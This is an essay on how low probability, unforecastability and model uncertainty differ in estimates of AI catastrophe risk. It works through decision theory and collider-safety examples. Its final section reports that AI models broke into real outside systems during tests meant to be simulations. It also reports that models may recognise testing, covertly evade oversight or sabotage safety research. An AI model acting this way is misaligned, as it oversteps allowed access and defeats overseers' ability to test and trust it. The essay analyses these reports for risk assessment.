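# Low probability, unforecastability and model uncertainty in arguments about AI catastrophe

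## Three different claims: unlikely, unforecastable, and based on a doubtful model

Most people who argue about AI catastrophe use the phrase to mean an event in which advanced AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. No such event has happened, so people argue about it largely in terms of probabilities. Someone who says "Nobody can seriously put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent" may mean that the chance is much smaller. They may instead mean that nobody can forecast such an event, so 1 percent or 40 percent would be just as arbitrary. Or they may mean that the particular argument that produced the 10 percent relies on an assumption that looks wrong.

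The three claims need different kinds of evidence. Showing that a catastrophe is unlikely takes evidence about the world, such as obstacles to building systems that powerful or defences likely to stop them. Showing that nobody can forecast it takes evidence about forecasters, such as their record on comparable questions, and anyone who doubts the argument has to examine its premises. Only the first claim is reassuring by itself. If forecasters have no skill here, the 10 percent estimate loses its support, but so does any lower one. If the argument is bad, a person who relied on it has to fall back on whatever else they know, which might warrant 2 percent or 30.

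Economists and philosophers drew most of these distinctions long before anyone applied them to AI, and people debating AI have adopted their vocabulary somewhat carelessly.

### Credence, models, reference classes and calibration

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a number between 0 and 1. The standard theory requires credences to obey the rules of probability, so a person's credences in "X" and "not X" must add up to 1. It also says that when a person learns that E is true, their new credence in X should equal their old credence in "X and E" divided by their old credence in E. Credences depend on what the person knows. If a coin has landed under a cup, someone who has peeked is certain of the result, while someone who hasn't should have a credence of about one half in heads, and neither is making a mistake.

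A model here is anything that turns assumptions into an estimate, such as a physical theory, a simulation, or a verbal argument with a number attached to each premise.

A reference class is a set of past cases whose frequency is used to estimate the probability of a new one. An insurer estimating a young driver's chance of an accident next year can use the accident rate among other young drivers. For an AI catastrophe, one could use past technologies that people feared would end the world, which gives a frequency of zero, or species that met a much more capable competitor, which gives a higher one. We can't tell from the frequencies alone which class is relevant.

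Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30 percent chance, about 30 percent of them occur. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, because one outcome can't refute a forecast of 10 percent. A calibrated forecaster may still lack skill. In a city where it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who says 30 percent every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

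### How the claims come apart

Low probability, unforecastability and model uncertainty do not imply one another. Low probability is a judgement, on any basis, that an event has a small chance of happening. An event is unforecastable if no method predicts it better than an uninformed guess, or if a model omits it from the outcomes it considers. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the theory, assumptions or calculation behind an estimate are right.

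A single ticket in a lottery of ten million is very unlikely to win. Its one-in-ten-million chance comes from simple counting, which nobody doubts, and the forecast that it will lose is about as safe as forecasts get. When a coin is known to be fair, heads is not unlikely and the model is again sound, but nobody can call the toss correctly more than half the time in the long run.

Now suppose that the coin comes from a workshop that makes trick coins, and that nobody knows which way or how strongly it is biased. The model on which heads and tails are equally likely is now in serious doubt, and quite probably false. Credence in heads on the first toss should arguably still be 1/2, because there is no reason to favour either side. The doubt affects how much that credence changes as tosses are observed. If every possible bias is treated as equally likely at the start, the learning rule gives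 a credence in heads of 2/3 after one head and 11/12 after ten heads in a row. For a coin known to be fair, the credence stays at 1/2 in both cases. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), the balance of evidence is the same for both coins before the first toss, but the weight of evidence is much greater for the fair one.

The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin made a similar point with three tennis matches, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. In the first, a spectator knows the players are equally good. In the second, the spectator has never heard of either player. In the third, the spectator has heard that one player is far better but not which. In all three, a credence of one half that the player serving first will win is reasonable, but watching a few games of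 the third match would push it close to 0 or 1.

Doubt about a model doesn't necessarily make its forecasts useless either. Medieval astronomers made useful predictions of lunar eclipses with Ptolemy's system, in which the Sun goes around the Earth. A sceptic could have rightly doubted the system and still had good reason to keep using its eclipse tables.

A military planner in 1900 who listed the weapons of the next fifty years would have left out the atomic bomb. Physicists had discovered radioactivity only four years earlier, and the neutron was still three decades away. The planner would not have considered the bomb at all, so its absence from the list gives no basis for assigning it a low probability. In 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford did consider getting power from atoms and judged it unlikely based on the physics he knew, dismissing the idea as "moonshine". Within about a day,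 Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

| Case | Is the event unlikely? | Can anyone forecast it? | Is the model in doubt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ticket winning a large lottery | Yes | Yes, "it will lose" is almost always right | No |
| A fair coin landing heads | No | No, nobody beats one half | No |
| A coin of unknown bias landing heads | No | Not before some tosses | Yes |
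| A lunar eclipse predicted from Ptolemy's system | No | Yes | Yes |
| The atomic bomb, seen from 1900 | The planner made no judgement | No, it was not on the list | The list had a gap nobody had noticed |

The three often occur together, which helps to explain why people confuse them. Forecasts tend to fail where models are poor. An event that no one has thought of gets no probability estimate, and people can easily mistake a missing estimate for zero. But doubt about a model can move an estimate up or down. It tends to raise a tiny estimate and lower a near-certain one, because it moves people towards what they would have believed without the model.

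### Outcomes nobody can predict and outcomes nobody has listed

Unforecastability covers two different situations. Everyone knows that the price of copper in twenty years will be some number of dollars, but they have no way to predict the number. The planner of 1900 was worse off, because the outcome was not among the possibilities considered. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on estimates of existential risk from AI, uses the term state-space uncertainty for doubt about whether the list of possibilities is complete. Many examples come from new technologies. Engineers developed the steam engine in the eighteenth century mainly to pump water out of flooded mines. Bell Laboratories at first declined to apply for a patent on the laser because its staff saw no use for it in telephony, but lasers now carry telephone traffic through glass fibre.

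Someone unsure of the copper price can spread their credence over a range, sign a contract that fixes the price, or keep some copper in stock. An outcome nobody has listed can't be given a probability, except through a catch-all entry for everything not thought of, and choosing that entry's probability is a separate problem. Grossi also discusses option uncertainty, doubt about what an action will lead to. For instance, if a nuclear accident leads governments to stifle reactor research, the world may keep running older, less safe reactors.

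Whether something is on the list also depends on how coarsely one describes it. "Advanced AI destroys humanity" has been on the list for decades, in fiction and then in academic work, but the particular sequence of events that would cause or prevent it may well be one that nobody has described. A writer who calls AI catastrophe unforecastable could therefore mean that nobody can give a good probability for the coarse description, or that nobody can list the detailed sequences. Evidence for the second claim is not automatically evidence for the first. For example, nobody can list all the ways a large company might fail over the next century, but for most companies it is still reasonable to forecast failure within that time.

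### Risk and uncertainty in Knight and Keynes

People who say that the odds of an AI catastrophe are unknown often call this Knightian uncertainty. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for measurable uncertainty and reserved "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. With risk, people know the distribution of outcomes in a group of instances, either from calculation or from statistics. With uncertainty, they generally cannot form such a group because the situation is "in a high degree unique".

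Knight bases this on a classification of cases by how alike they are, which he works out in an earlier chapter of *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*. The throws of a perfect die are alike in every way that matters, so arithmetic gives the chance of a six. Insurers can't calculate the chance that a building will burn this way, so they tabulate fires. With enough cases, a business can plan for even a substantial hazard. A champagne maker, for example, loses a nearly constant share of bottles to bursting and treats the loss as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer who is thinking about enlarging a factory has no such table, only an estimate. Knight grants that nothing is absolutely unique and that one can always form a class "if the bars are let down". One could count how many past factory extensions paid off, but he finds it hard to imagine anyone acting on the count. Any estimate for AI runs into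 this difficulty with reference classes, which Knight regarded as a matter of degree.

Knight did not conclude that people facing uncertainty can do without probabilities. He argues that a man who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls has to bet as if the chances were equal. He also holds that the difference between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty makes no difference to conduct when only a single instance is at issue. Sensible people rarely treat a case as wholly isolated, he adds, except when a decision puts a whole fortune or a life at stake. This is awkward for anyone who invokes Knight to keep numbers out of decisions about extinction, because on his account the distinction seems to matter least to the choice when the stake is all-or-nothing.

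Other passages in Knight come close to model uncertainty and to the unlisted outcome. A businessman forms an estimate, separately estimates how good it is, and acts on both. Knight also allows for events so "revolutionary and unexpected" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement. Townsend and colleagues (2024) go further and read Knight's true uncertainty as a question about what is possible at all, rather than about how often things happen. On that reading, it resembles Grossi's state-space uncertainty more than uncertainty about the copper price. Knight's passages about grouping instances fit this reading less well, and people who use the phrase "Knightian uncertainty" today seldom say which version they mean.

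In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes denied that every argument gives its conclusion a numerical probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also held that some pairs of probabilities cannot be ranked as greater or smaller. His example is deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk when the barometer is high but the clouds are black. Rain may then be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor equally likely, and Keynes thought it rational to decide on a whim.

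In a later article, *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) ranked examples by how uncertain they are. In his sense, roulette is not uncertain at all, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. His examples of full uncertainty were the prospect of a European war, the copper price and the interest rate twenty years ahead, and the position of private wealth-owners in 1970. He saw no scientific basis for calculating any probability for such things: "We simply do not know." The war began about two and a half years later. A reader in 1937 who took "uncertain" to mean "improbable" would have concluded that war was unlikely, which nothing in the article supports.

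Keynes went on to say that people who have to act without a proper calculation behave as if they had one, and fall back on conventions. They assume that the present is a better guide to the future than past experience would justify, and that existing prices and opinions sum up future prospects correctly. They also copy the majority, in case others are better informed. Any of these habits can be mistaken for a judgement of low probability. A person who expects next decade to look like this one, for lack of anything else to go on, will behave like a person with good evidence that no upheaval is coming.

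### What "black swan" means

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about probability, gave the three ideas a single popular name. In the prologue to *The Black Swan* (2007), he defines a black swan as an outlier, because nothing in the past points convincingly to its possibility, that has an extreme impact and that people explain after the fact in ways that make it seem predictable. This definition concerns evidence and expectation, but Taleb then shortens it to "rarity, extreme impact, and retrospective (though not prospective) predictability". By including "rarity", he adds a claim about how often such events happen to a claim about what anyone could have foreseen.

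A footnote in *The Black Swan* suggests that the rarity depends on somebody's expectations: "The highly expected not happening is also a Black Swan." In Taleb's story of the turkey, each day of feeding makes the turkey more confident of being fed the next day, until the day it is slaughtered. The slaughter was close to certain, since the farmer had scheduled it months earlier, but it was a black swan for the turkey because the turkey's model was wrong.

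An event's apparent rarity can also come from the choice of probability distribution. If a quantity follows a bell curve, the chance that it exceeds its average by more than six standard deviations is about one in a billion. Under a common alternative with the same spread but heavier tails (Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom), the chance is about one in a thousand. An analyst who has assumed the bell curve will call such an event extremely improbable and, when it happens, a black swan, though it might be more accurate to call it an uncommon event that was modelled with the wrong curve.

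A glossary definition on the forums where AI safety researchers write describes a black swan as a high-impact event that is hard to predict but not necessarily improbable, or as one that a model fails to account for and that breaks the model when it occurs. This definition is easier to use than one that requires rarity, though writers do not always keep to it. One forum post treats the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do) as a future black swan, and describes it as improbable, unpredictable and extremely impactful. The post argues that because AGI is unpredictable, a forecast such as a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2040 should have a very wide spread, and people should prepare for short timelines as well as long ones. That inference is reasonable, but widening the spread around 2040 makes very early arrival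 more probable, which is hard to reconcile with calling AGI improbable. The post later suggests that extreme outcomes may be more likely than they seem, and notes that AGI is already a known unknown, whereas black swans are usually things nobody had considered. Most of the post's advice would still hold without the claim that AGI is improbable.

### Whether every choice implies a probability

The same glossary definition includes a warning that an event called a black swan can still be assigned a probability, since making a decision that takes the event's plausibility into account amounts to assigning it one. This is the strict Bayesian view, whose modern form goes back to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, who inferred people's credences from the bets they would accept. Someone who will pay at most 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains has a credence of 0.3 in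 rain.

The argument applies even to people who refuse to name a probability. Suppose a government values the loss from an AI catastrophe at $100 trillion, but declines to spend $1 billion on a safeguard that would certainly prevent one. If it weighs costs against expected benefits, it is acting as if the chance of catastrophe were below one in 100,000. Declining because "we can't know the odds" therefore has the same effect as giving a very low estimate. This is a strong point against many people who think they have suspended judgement.

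The refusal only sets an upper limit on the person's probability, which could be one in a million or one in a billion. To get from upper and lower limits to a single number, the theory has to assume that, for any two bets, the person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them, and that these attitudes are consistent with each other.

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg 1961) describes choices that do not fit together in this way and that many reasonable people make deliberately. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. A player bets on the color of one ball drawn from the urn, and a winning bet pays $100. The player chooses first between betting on red and betting on black, and then between betting on "red or yellow" and betting on "black or yellow".

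| Bet | Possible chances of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | exactly 1/3 |
| Black | anything from 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | anything from 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | exactly 2/3 |

People usually choose red in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be the player's credences in the three colours. Choosing red over black requires *r* > *b*. Choosing "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" requires *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and so *b* > *r*, which contradicts the first choice. For example, a player who prefers red because black seems to have a chance of only 1/4 must give yellow a chance of 5/12. "Red or yellow" then has a 3/4 chance of winning, which is better than the 2/3 chance for "black or yellow". A dislike of risk cannot explain the pattern, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing, so the bets differ only in their chance of winning. Ellsberg tried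 the bets on several leading theorists, including Savage, who made the usual choices even though they violate his own axioms.

Players who avoid the bet on black do so because they do not know its odds. They have no evidence that black is less likely than red, and in the second pair they willingly choose a bet that includes black. An outsider who saw only the first choice could easily conclude that the players thought black unlikely, and anyone watching a government decline to act on an AI risk could make the same mistake. The urn example also shows that a dislike of unknown odds does not consistently favour inaction. Its effect depends on which option has the unknown odds, and with AI, both building a system and not building it may have them.

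People disagree about how much to conclude from the urn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many experiments find Ellsberg's pattern, though some find it less common than people had assumed. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein have suggested that players suspect a trick, which can be sensible when a stranger offers a bet. A Bayesian with a single credence for everything can have the same suspicion.

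For those who take the choices at face value, the natural remedy is an imprecise credence, which is a set or range of probabilities instead of a single number. In the urn, red gets exactly 1/3, while black gets a range from 0 to 2/3. Heads gets exactly 1/2 on a coin known to be fair but might get the whole range from 0 to 1 on a coin of unknown bias, so the credence itself reflects the difference in knowledge. Imprecise credences also allow a person to decline both sides of a bet. Someone with a single credence must find at least one side acceptable at any given price, but someone whose credence in an event runs from 0.1 to 0.6 can refuse both to buy and to sell, at 30 cents, a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens.

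A Bayesian may reply that this person is merely indifferent, which one number can easily represent. But if two options are exactly tied, adding a cent to one of them should break the tie. Often the person remains as undecided as before, which suggests that there was no tie. The Bayesian has a better reply about the two coins. People's beliefs include more than a single number for the next toss. A few tosses will change their credence about the unknown coin but not about the fair one, and this already reflects the difference in evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that but notes that it gives no reason to prefer betting on the fair coin, which is the preference that needed explaining.

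The width of a range is a poor measure of how much evidence a person has, because two reliable witnesses who contradict each other can provide plenty of evidence and still leave the range wide. A person whose committee starts with every possible opinion also never learns anything about the unknown coin, because however many heads come up, some member was so convinced of tails at the start that the lower end of the range for heads stays near 0.

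So the Bayesian is right that a choice commits the chooser to something about probabilities, but the critics have a good case that the commitment can be less precise than a single figure. Someone whose credence in an AI catastrophe runs from 1 to 40 percent cannot reasonably call the event negligible, and still has to decide what to do. Different rules for deciding with a range of probabilities lead to different choices, sometimes sharply different ones.

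## Particle collider safety: a tiny probability that depends on an argument being sound

Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva started up, some people feared that it would destroy the Earth. Physicists had already responded to similar fears about an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State, with calculations. One of these put the chance of disaster below two in a billion per year of operation. Hardly anyone outside particle physics can check such a calculation, but outsiders can still judge that experts get long calculations wrong more often than twice in a billion, which is certainly true.

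*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains how the chance of a flawed argument affects the risk estimate people should rely on. A physicist who calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe assumes that the theory, simplifications and arithmetic are good enough. The result is an inside estimate, the probability of an event if the argument is sound. Someone deciding whether to switch on the collider needs an all-things-considered estimate, which also allows for the chance that the argument is unsound.

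### How doubt about an argument changes the estimate

Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. If the catastrophe happens, the argument is either sound or unsound, and it can't be both, so the two probabilities add up:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability of X given A, written P(X|A), is P(X and A) divided by P(A). Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(X and A) = P(X|A)P(A), and the same step works for "not A". Therefore:

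P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The physicists' calculation supplies only P(X|A). Ord and colleagues take a reported risk of one in a billion and suppose that the argument behind it looks very solid, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw. They also suppose that a disaster would be unlikely even then, again with a chance of one in a thousand:

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

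The all-things-considered estimate is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the physicists refined their work and lowered the inside estimate to one in a trillion, the total would fall by only about 0.1%. Even a proof that the disaster is impossible would leave the total estimate at about one in a million if the proof had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed.

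"Not A" means only that this argument fails to show that the machine is safe, not that the machine is dangerous. P(X|not A) is therefore the probability a person should give X based on the rest of their evidence. This makes it the hardest number to estimate, and the physicists' paper doesn't help with that estimate.

Retraction rates give some evidence about P(not A). Ord and colleagues cite a study which found that journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers. The study estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Most retractions come from honest error, and many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Physics may well have a lower rate than biomedicine, but it would have to be many thousands of times lower before an estimate of one in a billion could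 be taken at face value.

The second term hardly matters for most estimates. If it adds 0.001 percentage points, a risk of 10 percent becomes 10.001 percent, but a risk of 0.001 percent doubles. Its importance also depends on the stakes. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire is negligible, but the same extra chance of a billion deaths amounts to a thousand expected deaths.

### Theory, model and calculation

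To judge how likely an argument is to fail, Ord and colleagues look separately at its theory, its model and its calculations. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity. The model consists of the asteroid's position, speed and mass, along with choices about what to leave out, such as the pull of other planets. The calculation turns all this into a probability of impact. If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, then

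P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

The last factor is independent of the other two because an arithmetical slip is as likely in a good model as in a bad one. The theory and the model only have to be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question at hand, as Ptolemy's system was for predicting eclipses. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the theory has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being inadequate, the model has a 1-in-100 chance of being inadequate, and the calculation has a 1-in-200 chance of being wrong. The argument then has about a 98.4 percent chance of being sound, and most of the doubt comes from the model.

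Calculations go wrong fairly often, even when the stakes are high. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another required metric. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug roughly 1 to 2 percent of the time. Ord and colleagues expect risk analysts to make fewer errors than this, though not by many orders of magnitude, and think a reasonable estimate is one error per thousand simple calculations.

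Their example of a failed model is Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in the Marshall Islands in 1954. The designers were leading experts in a hard science and knew that the stakes were high. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the nuclear physics, but their model of the explosion left out the break-up of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

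Ord and colleagues' example of a failed theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age. Kelvin calculated from the Earth's temperature and the way rock conducts heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old, but it is more than a hundred times older. Nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which heats the Earth from within, so Kelvin could not have found this gap by checking the work more carefully. Leaving out radioactivity today would be a modelling error. Kelvin also made a modelling error by treating the interior as rigid, which ignored the slow churning that carries heat upwards. The engineer John Perry pointed this out in 1895, and geophysicists now regard it as the bigger mistake. In practice it can be hard to tell which part of an argument has failed, but distinguishing errors of theory from errors of modelling still helps a reader look for weak points.

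### The safety arguments for RHIC and the LHC

One fear about RHIC was that it might produce strange matter, a hypothetical material containing a type of quark that ordinary atoms lack. If strange matter is more stable than ordinary matter, a negatively charged clump of it might attract atomic nuclei and convert them until it had consumed the planet. Physicists can't rule this out from theory alone, because their models of strange matter disagree widely.

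They relied instead on cosmic rays, which have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years. The Moon has no atmosphere to protect it from them, and it has survived. But a cosmic ray that hits the Moon strikes matter at rest, so any clump it made would fly off at great speed and might pass through harmlessly. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and could leave a clump that is nearly standing still. Arnon Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Some of the resulting clumps would slow down and end up inside newly forming stars, which would then explode. Astronomers know roughly how often stars explode, which limits how often dangerous clumps can form. The physicists derived their figure of less than two in a billion per year from this limit.

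Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in this argument. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 percent. Not every error would matter, and a flaw in the argument is far from implying that the planet would be destroyed. But the reported two in a billion remains the larger of the two terms only if the chance of disaster given a flaw is below about 1 in 1.5 million.

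The argument did turn out to have a flaw. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if natural collisions destroyed most planets, any observers would be living on a planet that had survived, and they would see much the same history as we do. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with a model of when planets form, and estimated the risk from accelerators at less than one in a trillion per year.

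So the correction made the risk look smaller. RHIC's safety case was unsound, but its conclusion was apparently still right, which is some evidence that P(X|not A) was low. Anyone who uses RHIC as a warning should acknowledge this. It is only one case, though, and the corrected estimate relies on more assumptions, including the planet-formation model and some disputed reasoning about observers.

At the LHC the main worry was black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano (2008) did not give a probability for disaster. They built an argument in three layers, so that each would still apply if the one before it failed:

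- Several different physical theories imply that a microscopic black hole would evaporate almost at once.
- If black holes did not evaporate, those made by cosmic rays should still carry an electric charge, and the Earth would stop them. Since the Earth has survived, the collider could be uniquely dangerous only if black holes quickly lose their charge but never evaporate, and this combination fits badly with known physics.
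- If black holes were both stable and neutral, then in some versions of the theory they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last. In the others, cosmic rays would long ago have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Their layered argument is better protected against mistakes than a chain of 30 steps, any one of which could break it. If three layers each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. But if there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake that defeats all three, the argument's chance of failing is at least 1 in 1,000.

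Ord and colleagues still did not think the safety report settled the matter. They counted the destruction of the Earth as at least 6.5 billion deaths and supposed that society would accept an expected toll of 1,000. The chance that the safety case is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, then has to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety case has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent. They considered it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument.

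This seems a little too severe. A person who lost all faith in the safety case would still know that the disaster depends on several speculative ideas all being true, which could justify a figure well below 0.15 percent. But somebody would have to make and defend that further argument. The LHC has been colliding protons since late 2009 without a disaster. This can't settle who was right, because everyone involved expected it to be safe, including those who thought the risk was one in a million.

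### Objections to the method

When the risk estimate an argument gives is extremely low, allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong will almost always raise the total, because almost any value of P(X|not A) will be higher than that estimate. Ord and colleagues accept that for estimates in general, such doubt could just as well lower the estimate as raise it.

The blogger Scott Alexander gives a fuller answer in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010). Suppose an election model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, and you know nothing else about the race. The programmers may have made a mistake, or someone may have swapped the candidates' names when publishing the result, and either is far more likely than one in a billion. Without the model, you would have given the incumbent about a 50 percent chance. It takes strong evidence to move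 far from 50 percent, so any weakness in the evidence moves you back towards it, even though a bug might also have hidden an even more lopsided figure.

By the same reasoning, Alexander accepts some tiny probabilities. The chance that Bob wins a lottery with a billion players is one in a billion, and learning that the draw might be rigged shouldn't change this, because there is no reason to think anyone rigged it for Bob. P(X|A) and P(X|not A) are therefore both one in a billion. The warning applies to tiny probabilities that come from a complicated argument, when a person without the argument would have believed something quite different.

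How far an argument can lower a probability depends on how much one trusts the argument. Alexander describes an online discussion in which people used cosmic rays to estimate the risk from the LHC at around 1 in 10<sup>22</sup> or 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>. Someone who is 99 percent sure that the cosmic-ray argument is sound can use it to divide their earlier estimate by a hundred at most, because there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is unsound and the earlier estimate still stands. A creationist calculated even more extreme odds of 10<sup>4,478,296</sup> to one against a living cell forming by chance. Alexander thinks the arithmetic is probably correct, but the calculation assumes that the parts of a cell came together all at once and at random. No biologist believes this, so the calculation is no evidence against evolution.

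A second objection is that the method would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so refusing to drop it seems just as likely to bring about the disaster, and the two risks cancel out. This reply works for pencils, but it doesn't cover new colliders or advanced AI, where someone has described a mechanism and the risks of going ahead and holding back are clearly different.

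Deciding what counts as a plausible mechanism is harder than this suggests. Sandberg later considered the risk that someone summons an army of demons. A sceptic would give this almost no chance, but many people believe in demons, and the sceptic might be wrong. If the sceptic moves even 1 percent of the way towards the believers' opinion, their credence becomes about 1 percent, which is far too high to ignore. The same reasoning then applies to the next conspiracy theory. The sceptic could avoid this by being extremely confident that the believers are wrong, but Sandberg finds that a bold claim about any widespread human belief. The formula can't settle this, because it takes the starting probabilities as given. Critics of AI risk raise a related problem called Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss seems to justify any demand.

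Finally, *Probing the Improbable* might itself be flawed, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge, so they apply the formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. The estimate in their example then becomes 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million. Even someone who is 90 percent sure the paper is wrong should therefore raise the reported estimate of one in a billion about a hundredfold.

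### The same formula applied to AI

The formula works for any argument that ends in a probability, including reassuring and alarming arguments about AI. The next two examples use invented numbers.

Suppose an analyst argues that a certain AI system has a 0.01 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A reader thinks the argument is 90 percent likely to be sound, and would put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent if it isn't. The reader's overall estimate is then 0.9 × 0.01 percent plus 0.1 × 5 percent, or about 0.5 percent, which is fifty times the analyst's figure.

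Suppose someone else argues for an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. A reader who gives this argument a 50 percent chance of being sound, and would otherwise fall back on an estimate of 5 percent, ends up with 0.5 × 80 percent plus 0.5 × 5 percent, or 42.5 percent. The doubt has nearly halved the estimate. Model uncertainty therefore moves both very low and very high estimates toward the middle, provided that the reader's fallback estimate lies between them. If the fallback were 90 percent, the same doubt would raise the estimate from 80 to 85 percent.

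The fallback, P(X|not A), is the number on which people who argue about AI disagree most. Changing it has very different effects in the two examples:

| Argument | Fallback of 0.1% | Fallback of 5% | Fallback of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside estimate 0.01%, trusted at 90% | about 0.02% | about 0.5% | about 3% |
| Inside estimate 80%, trusted at 50% | about 40% | 42.5% | 55% |

In the first row, the answer depends almost entirely on what the reader believed without the argument. Two people can read the same reassuring analysis, trust it equally and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of more than a hundred. In the second row, the answer depends less on the fallback and more on how much the reader trusts the argument. With trust of 20 percent and a fallback of 5 percent, the answer would be 20 percent. Attacking the premises of an alarming argument is therefore useful, but it can't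 bring the estimate below the critic's own fallback, which critics seldom state.

If one argument for a collider's safety fails, a good deal of established physics can still inform estimates of the risk. Much less is known about AI systems more capable than any that exist, and reasonable people start with very different estimates of the risk they pose. Estimates that multiply the probabilities of several steps have the same problem, since each step is itself an argument that might be wrong.

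### "Very low" risk in a developer's own assessment

AI developers now publish verdicts of this kind about their own products. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of the same language model, describes the models and how they were tested. One risk Anthropic assessed was misalignment, which here means a model acting against its developer's intentions or ordinary ethics, for example by sabotaging safety research. Anthropic judged the risk of significantly harmful outcomes from such actions to be "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview", its strongest earlier model.

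The verdict also depends on judgements that the model has no consistent hidden goals of its own, that it is no better than earlier models at evading safeguards, and that the tests fairly represent how it behaves when nobody is testing it. Mythos 5 showed more signs than earlier models of recognising when it was being tested, but Anthropic thought it "unlikely" that this had significantly undermined its conclusions.

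"Unlikely" usually means something much more probable than "very low". Suppose, for illustration, that "unlikely" means a 10 percent chance that the tests were misleading. To keep the total risk below 0.1 percent, the chance of serious harm if they were misleading would have to be below 1 percent. That may be true, because a model with bad intentions would still need an opportunity and would have to avoid being caught. But the verdict then relies on those obstacles as well as on the tests. Anthropic attached no numbers to its terms, so outsiders can't do this calculation.

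The card's summary originally gave the alignment risk as "low", and Anthropic changed this to "very low" two weeks later to match the detailed section. The slip was harmless, but it is the kind of copying error that Alexander had in mind. Adrian Kent likewise found mistakes in how different versions of the RHIC analysis stated its probabilities.

By August, Anthropic had changed its mind. The argument in its *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, or abilities to act against oversight without being noticed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains that the claims together would support a rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. In September, in the system card for the next version, Anthropic said the reason was recent disclosures about how models had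 behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic missed one of these cases when it first searched its records.

Anthropic moved from an inside estimate to an all-things-considered one, using words instead of numbers. It kept its argument but trusted it less, so it raised the stated risk without having concluded that the models were secretly hostile. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews such documents at length, agreed with the change and would have made it even if all the claims had seemed convincing.

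Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic admits many of the other claims would fail if the first one did. In this respect the case for the models is weaker than the layered argument for the LHC, which was designed so that each part would hold even if the others failed. If a model could hide its behaviour well, the tests, the record of earlier models and the absence of known incidents would all become less reassuring. Mowshowitz rejects another of the eight claims, that Anthropic has thought of all the important ways things could go wrong. That claim is hard to defend because it concerns possibilities that nobody has listed.

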